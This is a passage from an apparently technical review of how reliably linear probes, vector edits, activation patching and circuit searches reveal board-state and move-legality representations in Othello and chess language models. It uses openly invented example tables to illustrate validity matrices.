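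The evidence that such settings matter comes mostly from searches for circuits in language models. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, taking every option from published code. Just under half (7,561) produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour arises in the early layers, and the second most common was that it arises in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Even when both combinations used the same metric, which was the most influential setting, 59% of pairs led to different statements.

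Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the search found something, but a second analyst with equally reasonable settings would still often have reported a different part of the model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found instability even with the settings held constant. When they resampled the input data, the circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. But a threshold like this needs to be checked against the similarity expected by chance. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How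 It Is Compared*, repeated an extraction on the same network and got a similarity of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 they got from random selections of the same size. They also compared the ten most used attention heads in two versions of a network. The similarity was 0.67 when the software broke ties by listing order and 0.03 when it broke them at random.

Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits worked about as well on the other words as on the words used to find them, even though they looked specialised for the latter. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

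Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreements on GPT-2 by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This is the same formula as for probes, with chance as the null. Kappa was 0.015, so the circuits' mistakes were barely more alike than expected by chance. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* treats values above 0.6 as substantial agreement between methods, and warns that even then the agreement could reflect a shared bias. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Mahale's largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and two circuits can both do a task well while failing on different prompts. Still, low overlap between lists of components is weak evidence of different mechanisms, so it is better to compare what the components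 do.

These figures probably overstate the problem for board-game probes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections to choose from, and a small change in scores can push many of them across a threshold. A probe's accuracy is an average over thousands of squares and should be steadier. But the principle applies to any pair of methods, because a method that doesn't agree with itself can't be expected to agree with another one. Psychometrics has a formula for this:

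expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If a probe's results have a reliability of 0.9 and an edit's results have a reliability of 0.5, their correlation should be about 0.67 even when both measure the same thing. A researcher who doesn't know the reliabilities might mistake a correlation of 0.6 for partial disagreement when it is close to the maximum.

### Three tables from one study

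The invented study can produce three different tables, and the word "matrix" could refer to any of them.

**The results table** has a row for each method and a column for each feature. The predictions are in brackets.

| Method | Board state | Flipped discs | Opening | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.86 (above 0.5) | 0.70 (any) | 0.40 (any) | 0.05 (below 0.1) |
| Probe-vector editing | 0.88 (above 0.5) | 0.60 (any) | 0.04 (below 0.1) | 0.02 (below 0.1) |
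| Activation patching | 0.70 (above 0.5) | empty | 0.06 (below 0.1) | 0.03 (below 0.1) |

All the predictions hold. The probe can read the opening, but changing the opening has almost no effect, so the interventions add information that the probe could not provide. The table separates the board state from flipped discs much less clearly, since both score well wherever the study tested them. One cell is empty because the researcher found no swap that changes both whether a disc has just flipped and which moves are legal while leaving the other squares unchanged.

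**The correlation matrix** is the closest to Campbell and Fiske's original. It requires a profile, or list of scores over many cases, for each combination of method and feature. In the invented study, the cases are the 60 playable squares, each scored separately. The opening and coin features don't have separate values for each square, and patching changes many squares at once, so the matrix excludes all three, leaving two methods and two features.

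| Pair of profiles | What they share | Correlation over 60 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Board state by probe, board state by editing | feature | 0.45 |
| Flipped discs by probe, flipped discs by editing | feature | 0.38 |
| Board state and flipped discs, both by probe | method | 0.52 |
| Board state and flipped discs, both by editing | method | 0.30 |
| Board state by probe, flipped discs by editing | neither | 0.25 |
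| Flipped discs by probe, board state by editing | neither | 0.22 |

The same study now looks less convincing, because the two probe profiles correlate more strongly (0.52) than the two board-state profiles do (0.45), perhaps because discs near the centre flip often and are hard for any probe. But the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.22 to 0.63, and the true interval is wider because neighbouring squares are not independent, so the difference could easily be chance. Also, if the reliabilities of the two board-state profiles are 0.9 and 0.5, the highest correlation they could show is about 0.67, and 0.45 is two thirds of that.

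Layers would be much worse. The usual interval for a correlation r over n cases comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with limits z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.7 and n = 8, Fisher's z is 0.867 and the 95% margin is 1.96/√5, or 0.877. Converting the limits back into correlations gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.94. A correlation of 0.7 over eight layers is therefore compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. Raising the lower limit to 0.5 would take about 41 independent cases.

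Most features become easier to read with depth, so their scores also share a trend across layers. Over OthelloGPT's eight layers, Nanda and colleagues' probe scores for the board state and for flipped discs correlate at 0.997. The two features are related, but the correlation is this high mainly because both curves rise steeply and then level off. Any other feature with the same kind of curve would correlate with them almost as strongly.

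**The edit-and-read table** shows what happens to one feature when the researcher edits another. Li and colleagues did part of this when they probed later layers to check whether an edit had lasted. In the invented study, the edits act at layers 3 to 5 and the probes read after layer 7. The four middle columns give the share of cases in which the probe's prediction changes. The last column repeats the editing scores from the results table.

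| Edited feature | Board state | Flipped discs | Opening | Coin | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board state | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Flipped discs | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Opening | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Coin | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

High scores on the diagonal, where the edited and probed features are the same, are weak evidence that the network uses a feature. Even the coin feature scores 0.84 there. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, and a later probe for the same label is likely to respond to a similar direction, whether or not the network uses it.

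In the other cells, editing flipped discs changes the board-state reading in half the cases, while editing the board state changes the flipped-disc reading in under a third. This difference would be expected if the network uses flips to compute the board state. A correlation matrix can't show it, because the correlation between two profiles is the same in both directions. Alternatively, the two probe vectors may point in similar directions, so that pushing along one also pushes along the other, and the difference could come from edits of unequal strength. The researcher can check this by measuring the angle between the vectors, removing their shared component, and repeating the edits at matched strengths.

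## Board state: where probing and intervention agree

Researchers have both probed for the board state and edited it in at least six studies of Othello and chess networks, and the two methods largely agree in all of them. No other feature in the matrix has as much evidence from both methods. The agreement is hard to interpret, though, because the studies measure success differently and almost all the edits use directions found by probes.

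### The first probes and edits

Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes on OthelloGPT misclassified 1.7% of squares after the seventh of its eight layers, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy. In the trained network, the error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last, perhaps because the last layer mostly converts the board state into move predictions. Retraining the probes with 100 random seeds hardly changed the error rates (the standard deviation was under 0.1 percentage points), so the readings are very reliable, at least for this network.

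Each editing test used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations at the last move, from the fourth layer onwards, so that they represented a board with one square changed. On boards that a legal game could reach, the network then made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On unreachable boards, it made 0.06, compared with 2.59.

The list of top squares is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal square on it displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors means about one illegal square in every 17 positions. The unreachable boards are the more convincing half of the test, because no training game could contain an example of which moves are legal there.

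The choice of layers mattered a lot. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Editing only the deepest layers also didn't work well, which they attributed to the network having too little computation left to turn the new board into new moves.

They also used edits to map which squares the network's top move depends on, by changing each square in turn and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move flipped several discs in a line, only the first of them mattered, which follows from the rules of Othello. If the disc next to the played square changes colour, the move no longer flanks anything along that line, but if a disc further along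 changes colour, the move still flanks the discs before it. An average error count can't show that the network's output follows the rules in this much detail.

### Linear probes and vector edits

Nanda and colleagues tested the methods again on the same trained network. With relative labels, their linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The table gives the average errors after their edits, which add one probe vector at each layer, and after Li and colleagues' gradient method.

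| Aim of the edit | No edit | Gradient method | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing may work best because "empty" is the simplest of the three labels. Apart from the four centre squares, a square is empty exactly when it hasn't appeared in the record, regardless of flips. The first layer's attention heads already collect this information. The probes distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy just before those heads and 98.9% just after.

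"Mine" and "yours" are harder because they depend on flips. But probes may achieve some of their accuracy on these labels without any tracking of flips, because the record of where players placed discs already gives clues to the discs' colours. *How High Is 0.6?* defines headroom as the gap between what such simple inputs can predict and what the full input can predict. Only a score inside that gap is evidence that the network computes something more, so the range of informative scores is narrower than raw accuracy suggests.

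Nanda and colleagues also found that the network seems to work differently late in the game. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which applying the network's output map gave the right moves. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. The pattern was similar when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct. The network may have a shortcut for endgames, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves anyway. Board edits after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A successful edit shows that the board state can determine the moves, but the network may also reach the same moves another way.

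### Flipped discs

Nanda and colleagues also probed and edited the flipped-disc feature, which they call FLIPPED. Most discs don't flip on any given move, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore report F1, which combines the share of the probe's "flipped" predictions that are correct with the share of real flips it detects. F1 rose from 75% in the earliest layer they tested to 97% in the sixth.

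The edit subtracted the FLIPPED vector for one of the discs that the last move had flipped. If the network uses the feature, it should then choose moves as if that disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a 71% reduction, compared with 96% for the ordinary colour edits.

The result may be weaker because flips are an intermediate step. By the later layers, the network has already updated the board, so removing the record of the flip leaves the updated colour in place. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding, as summarised by Cao and colleagues, that a neuron in an early MLP fires after a flanking move and updates the board representation to flip the opponent's discs.

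It is also possible that FLIPPED has no effect of its own. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who just moved, so for the player about to move it is always "yours". The FLIPPED vector for a square therefore probably overlaps with the "yours" vector for the same square, and subtracting one would partly subtract the other. The results look roughly like those of a weaker colour edit. Removing the shared component and repeating the edit would help distinguish the two explanations. The answer also matters for later work, because Singh and colleagues use the FLIPPED probes, along with the board-state probes, to check their descriptions of individual neurons.

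### A different probe and different rules

A linear probe for the whole board has a separate direction for each of 192 combinations of square and label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with a more economical design. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a linear map M that turns the residual vector x into a small matrix B:

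B = M(x)

score for label c on square s = r_sᵀ B f_c

The probe represents each square with 52 numbers and each label with 2. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and still decodes the board with 99% accuracy. A standard low-rank compression of the linear probe to about the same size reached only 85%. So the 192 directions seem to share a structure in which squares and labels combine in a regular way.

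To edit a square, Lee and colleagues replace the old label's vector with the new label's in the product of r and f, convert the difference back into a direction in the residual stream, and add it at every layer. Errors were close to zero in 1,000 test positions, even for edits that changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear probes did about as well in the same test.

This result adds less to the matrix than one might expect. Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for every test position, and every combination of strengths when they edited several squares. The near-zero errors therefore show that a good strength exists for almost every position, and a single fixed strength would probably do worse. The new probe also finds nearly the same directions as the old one. With 64 numbers per square, it is the linear probe written in another form, and with 56 the directions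 are still very similar. Agreement between such similar procedures is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

Chawla and colleagues changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. In another, DelFlank, flanked discs disappear, and players may move to any empty square next to a disc of their own. They trained networks on equal numbers of ordinary Othello games and games from one variant, so that the same moves could lead to different boards depending on the game. They then trained separate linear probes for each game. Vectors from one game's probes could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as vectors from the matching probes.

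The transfer is useful evidence because a probe can pick up statistical regularities that have little to do with the board, such as which discs tend to share a colour in ordinary Othello. Many of these regularities should change with the rules, so a vector that still works under different rules is more likely to represent the state of the square.

But the transfer also shows that an edit can succeed with a direction that is only roughly right. For NoMidFlip, the two games' probe vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so it isn't surprising that they were interchangeable. For DelFlank, the similarity was only about 0.67, and the edits still worked. At that similarity, a push along the other game's vector moves the activations about two thirds as far in the matching direction as an equally long push along the matching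 vector. Chawla and colleagues also edit all eight layers at once and acknowledge that this may push harder than necessary.

A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square stands for another. The raw similarity between the two games' probe vectors was about 0.03, no better than chance. It rose to 0.98 after Chawla and colleagues rotated one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, while the same procedure on random vectors gave 0.68. They then estimated a single rotation from the activations, without using probe weights, and applied it to the residual stream while the network was processing an ordinary game. At any of the first seven layers, the rotation made the network predict the right moves in Iago's scrambled tokens almost perfectly. This intervention doesn't depend on a probe, but it rotates everything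 in the activations together, so it can't show that the board state in particular is responsible for the change in predictions.

### Chess

The successful Othello edits come from networks trained on random games. The version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games gave worse results. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of squares in it, and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the version trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that the championship version can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

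Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship dataset was too small, and trained 8-layer and 16-layer networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as it contained. The networks read each game as a string of characters. A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which made 13 labels. The best probe on the 16-layer network was 99.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

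To test an edit, Karvonen found the piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe vector for that piece on its square, and sampled five moves from the edited network. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of these moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were legal, because the network usually moved the missing piece.

Deleting a piece is in one way an easier test than recolouring a disc, because most other moves stay legal and a network could score well just by not moving that piece. The edit must have done more than make the network less likely to move the piece, however. The edited network's moves were legal on the original board 85.4% of the time, which is 6.6 percentage points below the rate on the board without the piece. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, such as moving a queen onto the square it had occupied. The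 unedited network almost never played such moves, since 99.9% of its moves were legal on the original board.

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network:

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Change from no edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
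| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The success rate was 41.0% with no edit and 90.4% with edits at several layers. Editing the fifth layer alone worked almost as well as editing several. Editing the last layer did almost nothing, and editing either of the first two was worse than no edit, probably because a strong push so early disrupts later computation. The edits also had side effects. In one example, deleting a pawn made the positions of other pawns less distinct to the probe. Choosing the best edit strength separately for each move raised the success rate to about 98%, which suggests that some failures came from poorly chosen strengths rather than wrong directions.

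Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran a similar test on a 12-layer chess network of their own. They introduced a measure called legal move probability mass:

P(y | B) = the sum of y_v over all tokens v that can form part of a legal move on board B

where y_v is the probability that the network gives to token v. Unlike a count of the top squares, this measure takes account of how confident the network is. However, it doesn't penalise a network for overlooking legal moves, and one that put all its probability on a single legal move would score 1.

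After Davis and colleagues subtracted the probe vector for the piece on the network's preferred square, the network put 88.8% of its probability on moves that were legal without the piece. The baseline, from a separate sample in the same study, was 41.0% for the unedited network. This baseline is very close to Karvonen's 40.5%, as expected, because both tests remove the piece that the network was most likely to move. Davis and colleagues' probes were less accurate than Karvonen's, with a peak of 95%.

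Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in this case 12,288. Many researchers hoped that these features would be cleaner than the raw activations. These edits succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 88% for edits based on ordinary linear probes, and the network scores almost exactly 41% with no edit. The improvement over no edit was statistically significant only because the sample was so large (more than 400,000 interventions), and Davis and colleagues consider it too small to matter.

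Another of Davis and colleagues' conditions is called "patch", although it isn't activation patching in the usual sense. They took the activation from six tokens later in the same game, scaled it down, and added it to the current activation instead of replacing it, so the result mixes two positions. A turn normally takes two tokens in their notation, so six tokens later it is also the other player's turn. The network put 0.550 of its probability on moves that were legal on the original board and 0.620 on moves legal on the later one. These low scores show that mixing two positions disrupts the network's move predictions, but they aren't evidence about whether a true swap of the board state would work.

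### The results on a common scale

The table below rescales the main results so that 0 is the null baseline and 1 is perfect.

| Study and edit | Probe accuracy (null) | Probe score | Result of edit (no edit) | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, change one square, reachable boards | 98.3% (73.8%) | 0.94 | 0.12 errors (2.68) | 0.96 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flip a disc | 99.6% (61.8%) | 0.99 | 0.10 errors (2.72) | 0.96 |
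| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc | 99.6% (61.8%) | 0.99 | 0.02 errors (2.73) | 0.99 |
| Karvonen, delete a piece, 16 layers | 99.6% (74.7%) | 0.98 | 92.0% legal (40.5%) | 0.87 |
| Davis and colleagues, delete a piece, linear probe | 95% (78%) | 0.77 | 0.888 legal (0.410) | 0.81 |
| Davis and colleagues, delete a piece, sparse autoencoder | 88% (78%) | 0.45 | about 0.41 legal (0.410) | about 0 |

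The rows use different kinds of null, so small differences between them mean little. Li and colleagues and Karvonen probed untrained networks, Nanda and colleagues guessed each square's most common state, and the 78% is the accuracy of a linear probe on Davis and colleagues' token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. But in every row with a probe trained directly on the activations, both methods are far above their baselines. The exception is the last row, where a probe that reads the board moderately well gives an edit with almost no effect. This shows that high scores on these tests aren't automatic.

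### How much the shared direction matters

All the edits in the table use directions from the same probes, or the same kind of probe, that produced the accuracy figures. If the probe for d4 actually detected a different feature that correlates with the disc's colour, the two methods could agree and both be wrong.

For board state, it seems unlikely that some other feature explains much of the agreement. The researchers scored the edits by the network's moves, and probe accuracy alone doesn't guarantee the right moves. To pass this test, another feature would have to add and remove the same moves as the colour of d4 does across many positions, including ones that no legal game can reach. Such a feature would be equivalent to the colour of d4 for most practical purposes.

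The vectors seem to work through the later layers, which must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board, rather than by directly changing the scores of particular output squares. If they changed those scores directly, adding them at the last layer should work well. But this had almost no effect in Karvonen's network, and Li and colleagues also got poor results from editing only the deepest layers. In Othello, the moves that an edit should make legal also depend on the surrounding discs, so a fixed change to the output scores couldn't be right in every position.

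The shared direction is more of a problem for claims about exactly how the network represents the board. The DelFlank result shows that edits can work even when the direction is fairly inaccurate, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the network uses the probe's vector. The vector for one square may also carry information about its neighbours, as Karvonen's blurred pawns suggest. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing other squares and found no clear benefit.

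Some evidence about the board doesn't come from probe-vector edits:

- **The weights for "empty".** Nanda and colleagues calculated from the network's weights what the first layer's attention heads write into the residual stream when a player uses a square. This had an average cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probe's "empty" vector, so the probe's direction is close to the opposite of one that the network itself writes. It is the most direct evidence that a probe found the network's own direction, but it covers only the easiest of the three labels.
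- **Different routes to the same position.** Davis and colleagues found that chess games reaching the same position by different moves have unusually similar activations, increasingly so in deeper layers. Such games often share most of their moves in a different order, which could account for some of the similarity.
- **Alignment between models.** Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and aligned their internal representations with linear maps. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching board positions without supervision, and conclude that the models learn the layout of the board. The layout is a matter of which squares lie next to each other, though, and a model could represent it without tracking what stands on each square.

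There are also fewer separately trained networks than studies. Li et al., Nanda et al. and Lee et al. all studied OthelloGPT, and Chawla et al. trained each of their networks only once. The chess results help address this because they come from new networks, a different game and human play.

The results strongly support the view that these networks represent the board state in a form that a linear probe can read, and that their later layers can use it to choose moves. The evidence that the probes have found the exact directions the networks use is much weaker and comes mostly from "empty" squares. Edits also can't show that a network always relies on the board state, since in Othello endgames the network often seems to compute the legal moves before it has computed the full board state.

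## Move legality: a feature that is also the measure of success

Legality is harder to place in the matrix than board state. To test board state, researchers edit the network's representation of a square and then measure which moves it predicts. With the legal next moves, the feature they test is also the output they measure. A probe can read the legality of the played move from the activations, but it is unclear how changing that feature should affect the output.

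### The legal next moves as feature and yardstick

After the opening move c4, White's legal moves are c3, c5 and e3. A researcher could test whether OthelloGPT represents this by training a linear probe for each square on the final residual vector x. But the network's own last step is already very similar. Leaving aside a normalisation step, its score for c3 is

score(c3) = u · x

where u is the row for c3 in the output map. A probe for "c3 is legal" is also a weighted sum of x, so it can succeed by learning something close to u. Its accuracy would then only confirm that the network predicts legal moves, which is already clear from the output.

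Editing this close to the output is no more informative than probing. Adding a·u to x raises the score for c3 by a(u · u), which is positive whenever a is positive. Because the edit can't fail, neither its success nor its perfect agreement with probing would be evidence of anything. Both tests are more informative in earlier layers, where they could fail.

It is tempting to count successful board edits as evidence about legality too, since they change which moves the network predicts as legal. The same position shows why this doesn't work:

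1. The board and the player to move determine the legal next moves. After c4, White's are c3, c5 and e3.
2. The researcher edits d4 from "yours" to "mine". On the edited board, White's legal moves are b4, c5, d6, e3 and f4.
3. The researcher compares the network's top five squares with those five moves.
4. If they match, the edit has changed something that the network uses to choose moves. The most likely candidate is the state of d4, because that is what the probe vector stands for.
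5. The legal moves come into this argument only as the answer key in step 3. The researcher hasn't located a representation of legality inside the network, or changed one separately from the board.

The result therefore belongs in the board-state column. Entering it under legal next moves as well would count one measurement twice. Any feature edit that succeeded by this measure would also fill the legality cell, so the cell would not be evidence about legality in particular. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* uses legality as an outcome in the same way. Its maps show how changing each square affects the probability of a chosen move, and the probability rises when the change would make the move legal.

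Legal moves are also a coarse measure of the board state, because different boards can have the same legal moves. If we erase the black disc on c4, White's only legal moves are still c3, c5 and e3, so an edit that erased the disc perfectly would get the same score as an edit that did nothing.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a column is a legal move until it is full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether a model allows the same continuations after two different move sequences that lead to the same board. The version of OthelloGPT trained on random games does well on this test, which is good evidence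 that its predictions depend on the board and not on the order of moves. However, the test uses only the model's outputs, so its result belongs in neither the probing cell nor the intervention cell.

### Probing for the legality of the played move

The legality of the played move avoids this overlap because the network never has to predict it. Cao and colleagues studied it using the three kinds of violation described earlier: moving to an occupied square, moving to an empty square without flanking anything, and making a move that is legal only for the opponent. OthelloGPT breaks these rules fairly rarely. Of the 1,000 complete games it generated, 885 contained no illegal move.

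For the probes, Cao and colleagues took positions from 800 games and paired each real move with one illegal substitute of each kind, where available. The probes read the residual stream at the move's token, after the sixth of eight layers, and were tested on games not used in training. One probe separates legal moves from illegal ones. The other has four classes, one for legal moves and one for each of the three violations.

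Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. If z_t is the residual vector at move t, the step length is

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

They compare each step with the usual step at the same move number in legal games, and reverse the sign so that an unusually short step gets a high score, g_t. The final score compares the four steps from move t onwards with the four before it:

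S_t = √2 × (average of g_t to g_{t+3} − average of g_{t−4} to g_{t−1})

The table gives the main results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal move.

| Method | Comparison | Measure | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | legal or illegal | accuracy | 0.890 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | legal or illegal | AUROC | 0.942 | 0.50 |
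| Linear probe | legal or one of three violations | accuracy | 0.776 | 0.25 |
| Step length | legal or illegal | AUROC | 0.681 | 0.50 |
| Step length | legal or not flanking | AUROC | about 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Step length | legal or occupied square | AUROC | about 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Step length in the best sparse autoencoder | legal or illegal | AUROC | about 0.75 | 0.50 |

The probes clearly beat guessing, but guessing is a weak baseline. As a check, Cao and colleagues tried to separate one legal move from another in the same game, and got an AUROC of 0.49. This shows that the procedure doesn't create differences where there are none, but leaves open how well a probe could do from the square and the move number alone. For instance, corners are almost never legal early in the game, and squares near the centre are usually occupied late. The matched sequences share a history but still end on different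 squares. A probe on an untrained network, or one that sees only the square and the move number, would be a better baseline, but Cao and colleagues report neither.

Oddly, the four-way probe also does worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64. These should be the easiest violations to detect, because the centre squares have no tokens, so the illegal token always repeats an earlier one. The probes may rely partly on how many discs the move flipped, which could explain this. Every legal move flips at least one disc, while a move that flanks nothing flips none. A move to an occupied square can still line up with discs that it would flank if the square were empty, so flips would be a less reliable clue there. This would also fit the step-length results, because the represented board changes less when nothing flips, and the step should then be shorter. It is one of several explanations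 that the study leaves open.

Cao and colleagues also find that the probe directions for the three violations all have negative cosine similarity with one another, which they attribute to the violations being mutually exclusive. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cao and colleagues measure each direction from the average of the four classes, and vectors measured from their own average tend to point away from each other.

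The step-length detector is too weak to rely on for single moves, because it flags 37% of the legal control moves even at the threshold that best balances false positives and false negatives. The sparse autoencoder result is somewhat better, but it is the best of eight, and Cao and colleagues chose it on the same 500 games they used to score it. However, they mainly want to know whether violations leave any trace in the activations that can be found without supervision, and an AUROC of 0.68 is enough to show that they do.

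None of these tests is an intervention in the sense used here. Replacing a token changes the input and everything the network computes from that point on. Cao and colleagues explicitly leave causal claims to future work, and ask whether one could push the activations towards each kind of violation. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, also report a correlation. They took a network trained on real games, tested it on sequences of random legal moves, and found that when it predicted an illegal move, its attention also lacked a clear causal structure. This result concerns the legality of the network's predicted move, and they did not edit legality either.

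### How the network finds the legal moves

The evidence suggests that OthelloGPT doesn't always work out the complete board before applying the rules, so a separate column for the legal next moves may add information.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Because the network may not need all 64 squares to find the legal moves, they repeated the comparison with only the smallest set of squares that makes each legal move playable. The correct moves still often appeared first. They suggest that late in the game the network may combine whether a square is empty with simpler clues, such as whether the current player's discs surround it.

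The comparison isn't entirely even. Late in the game, few empty squares are left, so a rough rule can get the whole list of moves right by luck. But Nanda and colleagues read the board with probes trained separately for each layer, and read the moves with an output map that the network learned only for its last layer. This should make the moves seem to emerge in later layers than they really do. Nanda and colleagues also mention that early layers might make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board, which would explain why board edits still work in endgames.

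In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the steps the model takes from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has the right pattern. After c4, for example, c3 is legal because c3 is empty, d4 is "yours" and e5 is "mine". They counted 1,036 such patterns across the board, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 MLP neurons that each detect, with an F1 above 0.99, a small group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers cover 75% of all patterns.

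Lin and colleagues then ablated these neurons one at a time. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03%. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that this helps the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as training on random games requires.

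They also applied the output map to every layer and found that legal moves gain support gradually from layer to layer. Illegal squares next to an occupied square tend to score higher than other illegal squares, although an occupied neighbour alone doesn't make a move legal. Other neurons respond mostly to the move number, which helps predict legality because edges and corners become legal late. Their best guess is that the network adds up many independent local rules, some of which are usually but not always right, though they can't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

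"Heuristics" may not be the right word for the part that finds legal moves. A reader of the post points out in a comment that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and that running them in parallel would make the algorithm hard to recognise. The 1,036 patterns cover every way a move can be legal, so a network that checked all of them correctly would be applying the rule exactly. More important for the matrix, the network seems to have components that respond to the legality of particular moves and are distinct from its representation of single squares. A researcher could change these components without changing the network's representation of the board.

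Singh and colleagues came closest to doing so. They trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board state, the last move and the flipped discs. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal and in positions where only the other did.

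| Effect on the move | Pattern whose neurons they ablated | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

When Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre, the last row became 7.7% against 0.8%. So the ablation affects a move's legality along one line much more than the same move's legality along another, which is fairly specific evidence that the network uses these neurons. But the move usually keeps much of its probability, so other components must support it too.

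Legal-move accuracy, the usual measure, fell only from 0.99996 to 0.994 after the ablation, so it would not have shown most of this effect. Illegal squares get almost no probability, so a legal square can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one. Researchers who want to edit legality should therefore measure probabilities as well as checking which squares rank highest.

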